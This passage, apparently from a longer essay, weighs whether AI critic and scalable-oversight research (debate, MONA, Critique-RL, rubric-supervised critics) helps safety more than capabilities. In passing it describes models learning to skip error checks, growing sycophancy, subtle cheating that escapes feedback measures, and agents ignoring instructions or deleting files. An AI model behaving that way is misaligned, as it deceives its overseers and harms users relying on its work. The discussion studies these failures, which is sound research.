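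A comment on *Quick thoughts* makes the first half of the argument more forcefully. The commenter writes that once it becomes possible to train models beyond human level, capabilities researchers will make this their top priority, so the problem won't be neglected. The commenter would support only narrower work on supervising AI where human values are at stake, such as judgments about people's wellbeing.

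The spread of AI code reviewers fits the first half of the dilemma fairly well, since companies have an obvious commercial reason to build them. The second half is harder to check because companies don't say whether they use critics in labeling.

Roger listed three kinds of progress that would escape the dilemma:

- methods that improve feedback at little cost but are hard enough to develop that companies wouldn't do it by default
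- convincing demonstrations of what goes wrong without the method
- methods that make AI better at work that matters for safety, such as thinking about alignment, than ordinary training would

Shah thought that research on debate was mostly progress of the first kind and partly of the third. He reasoned that getting any benefit from debate will probably take many fiddly design decisions, which are expensive to test because testing them means training models against each other. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment supports his view, since they had to penalize long comments before their critic was useful. A company whose first critic failed for this reason might reasonably conclude that critics don't work.

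Shah made the same point about MONA, a training method that rewards each of a model's steps according to an overseer's approval and never for what happens later. He expects bad results if a company first tries MONA when it urgently needs it, and much better results if the company has practiced. He also described how a method could measurably improve quality in ways that nobody had thought to look for. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding model to skip error checks because programs then run faster. Errors turn up once the code is in use, but the developers blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. If they then trained a second model with MONA, they might notice that its code had far fewer bugs.

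Roger answered that companies would switch to such methods anyway once they saw problems of this kind. He would advise them to spend their safety budget elsewhere unless the method cost very little or there was decent evidence of hidden, catastrophic problems that it would solve. By the end, their disagreement was mostly about how likely such hidden problems are. For critic-assisted labeling, the equivalent question is how many serious flaws get past labelers and never cause trouble visible enough for a company to trace to its labels.

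### The same argument about human feedback

Researchers had this dispute earlier about RLHF itself, which has a longer history to draw on. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends the work he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He mainly argues that debate and recursive reward modeling need the same machinery as RLHF, especially a way of learning a reward from an expensive overseer, so somebody had to get the simple version working first. Researchers can also learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it.

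Christiano accepts that RLHF made AI more useful, but thinks it sped up AI development only slightly. His wild guess is that his own involvement accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. An acceleration of 0.3% over four years is about four days. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they found out.

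A commenter objected that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered much more, and that training on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect. After the commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF.

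Another commenter objected to this defense that if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early does little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing things sooner still matters. This seems right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If safety researchers develop a good critic six months sooner, companies get better labels and more capable models six months early, and the researchers get six more months to learn how critics fail. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the researchers do with the extra time.

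Christiano wants each project to improve RLHF to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. He is especially excited about one kind of work, training AI to give more correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge the results and no other feedback exists. A critic for short programs that experienced labelers can check and run is harder to justify by this standard than one that extends what people can supervise. Krueger would rank the two the other way round, objecting most to the work Christiano is keenest to defend. They disagree less about what critics do than about whether people should prepare for AI whose work they can't judge or try to prevent such AI.

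### Critics that help the model instead of the judge

Some later researchers have used the name "scalable oversight" for what McAleese and colleagues call self-correction, in which critiques improve the model's answers rather than the human judge's verdicts.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents critics as an effective method for scalable oversight, but no person reads the critiques in its training procedure. One model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the first model revises it. Reinforcement learning trains only the critic, with rewards that depend on the known correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the method plainly increased capability, improving results by 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and by 5.70% on others.

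The experiment also showed that rewarding a critic for helping a model does not necessarily make it better at judging the model's answers. Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was correct, but the critic became too cautious and often let wrong answers stand. They then gave it 1 point when a wrong answer became right but only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This critic corrected more mistakes but also led the other model to abandon more correct answers. Each critic got better at judging one sort of answer and worse at judging the other, so neither became better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues solved this by training the critic to give correct verdicts first, and only then adding the reward for good revisions.

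This counts against the idea that a company working only on its model's answers will get a good overseer as a by-product. But it also fits Roger's argument, because the poor verdicts were holding back the revised answers, which gave the researchers a reason to improve the verdicts. Their fix relied on known answers, so it wouldn't be available for work that nobody can judge. Companies may have less success with that work without research aimed at oversight.

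The critic in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is even further from the original idea. It predicts scores instead of writing comments, so a labeler would have little to check. The data came from about 38,000 conversations in which people used coding agents for real work, divided into about 152,000 requests. The researchers measured success by how much of the agent's code survived in the final version, but they could do this for only 4% of the requests. They therefore had another AI model label every request for 24 signs of trouble, such as too little testing or a frustrated user, and trained the critic to predict both these signs and success.

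Wang and colleagues used the critic in three ways. It picked the best of eight attempts at a programming task, which raised the success rate by 15.9 points over a random pick in cases where reranking was possible. It also stopped unpromising work early and selected examples for further training. In all three uses, a critic trained on people's corrections and complaints evaluated the model without further human input.

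The tool still has some use for safety. The signs of trouble include ignoring instructions and taking risky actions without permission, and a developer could use the critic to find such behavior and train against it. Whether a critic counts as capabilities research therefore depends on what developers use it for as well as how it works, because they can use the same scores to get more tasks done or to stop an agent from deleting files it was told to leave alone.

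### Showing that safety gains more

The charge can hold whichever way critics help labelers. If critics only catch slips, a model that learns not to make the "/safedir" mistake writes safer code, but it is also easier for its developer to sell. If critics let people supervise work they couldn't judge before, developers can train models on that work for the first time. That might add more to capabilities than reducing labeling errors would, so the charge would be more serious if critic-assisted labeling succeeded as scalable oversight in the strict sense.

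To answer the charge, defenders of critic-assisted labeling have to show not only that critics work but that they produce what Ren and colleagues call differential progress, meaning that safety improves more than it would have through general gains in capability.

A 2026 exchange about Sampura Research shows how easily work on safety and work on capabilities get mixed up. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the nonprofit, with an initial grant of $11 million, to build better judges of AI behavior by combining human and AI judgment. Sampura aims to help safety more than capabilities, but also wants its methods to work on datasets that measure capabilities. A commenter argued that these aims directly conflict, because the best way to do well on Sampura's planned leaderboard would be to find techniques that improve oversight of everything, and those wouldn't favor safety. One could still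 believe that advancing both at the same speed does more good than harm, but that is a subtler claim and needs its own defense.

The two aims are compatible in principle, since a method can work on both kinds of task and still help more with one. But a developer would have to measure both to know, and a good way is to compare equally capable models. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model solves 60% of programming tasks, and 6% of its accepted solutions contain a hidden security hole. After training with critic-assisted labels, it solves 70%, and only 3% contain one. To tell whether greater capability alone explains the drop, the developer would also need to train a larger model on ordinary labels until it solves 70%. If 6% of the larger model's accepted solutions have a hole, the critic has halved the rate of holes at the same level of capability. If only 3% do, greater capability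 alone would have brought the same benefit.

Christiano discusses the risks of RLHF in similar terms, asking how dangerous a model is at a fixed level of usefulness. He thinks the differences between training methods are probably small and need empirical study. This comparison leaves out the danger of reaching that level sooner, so it can't satisfy anyone who, like Krueger, thinks some abilities are better left undeveloped.

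Developers could also look at properties that don't improve as models become more capable. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were more sycophantic. If labelers with a critic stopped rewarding flattery, and the trained model then flattered users less, general progress would be an unlikely explanation. But a low correlation with capabilities isn't sufficient alone. Ren and colleagues note that it is little evidence of a benchmark's quality, since the benchmark might be measuring something unimportant.

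Manifund, a funding platform for charitable projects, lists a 2026 project that would test ways to combine human and AI judgment on a more specific safety task: identifying harm in conversations with AI. The researchers plan to collect cases on which people and AI each score below 70% alone. This would come closer to answering the charge than another test on science questions. But a safety task that is hard today could still become easy for the next general model, so the researchers would need to check whether scores rise with general ability, as they do on GPQA.

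Roger's exchange with Shah suggests a more demanding test. Roger was interested in whether debate could prevent subtle cheating that makes models more dangerous but doesn't show up in standard measures of feedback quality. A critic that did this would improve safety without improving the scores companies use to compare training methods. Companies would then have no commercial reason to develop it, which would answer the claim that they would do the work anyway. But they would also have little reason to pay for it unless researchers could demonstrate the harm it prevents.
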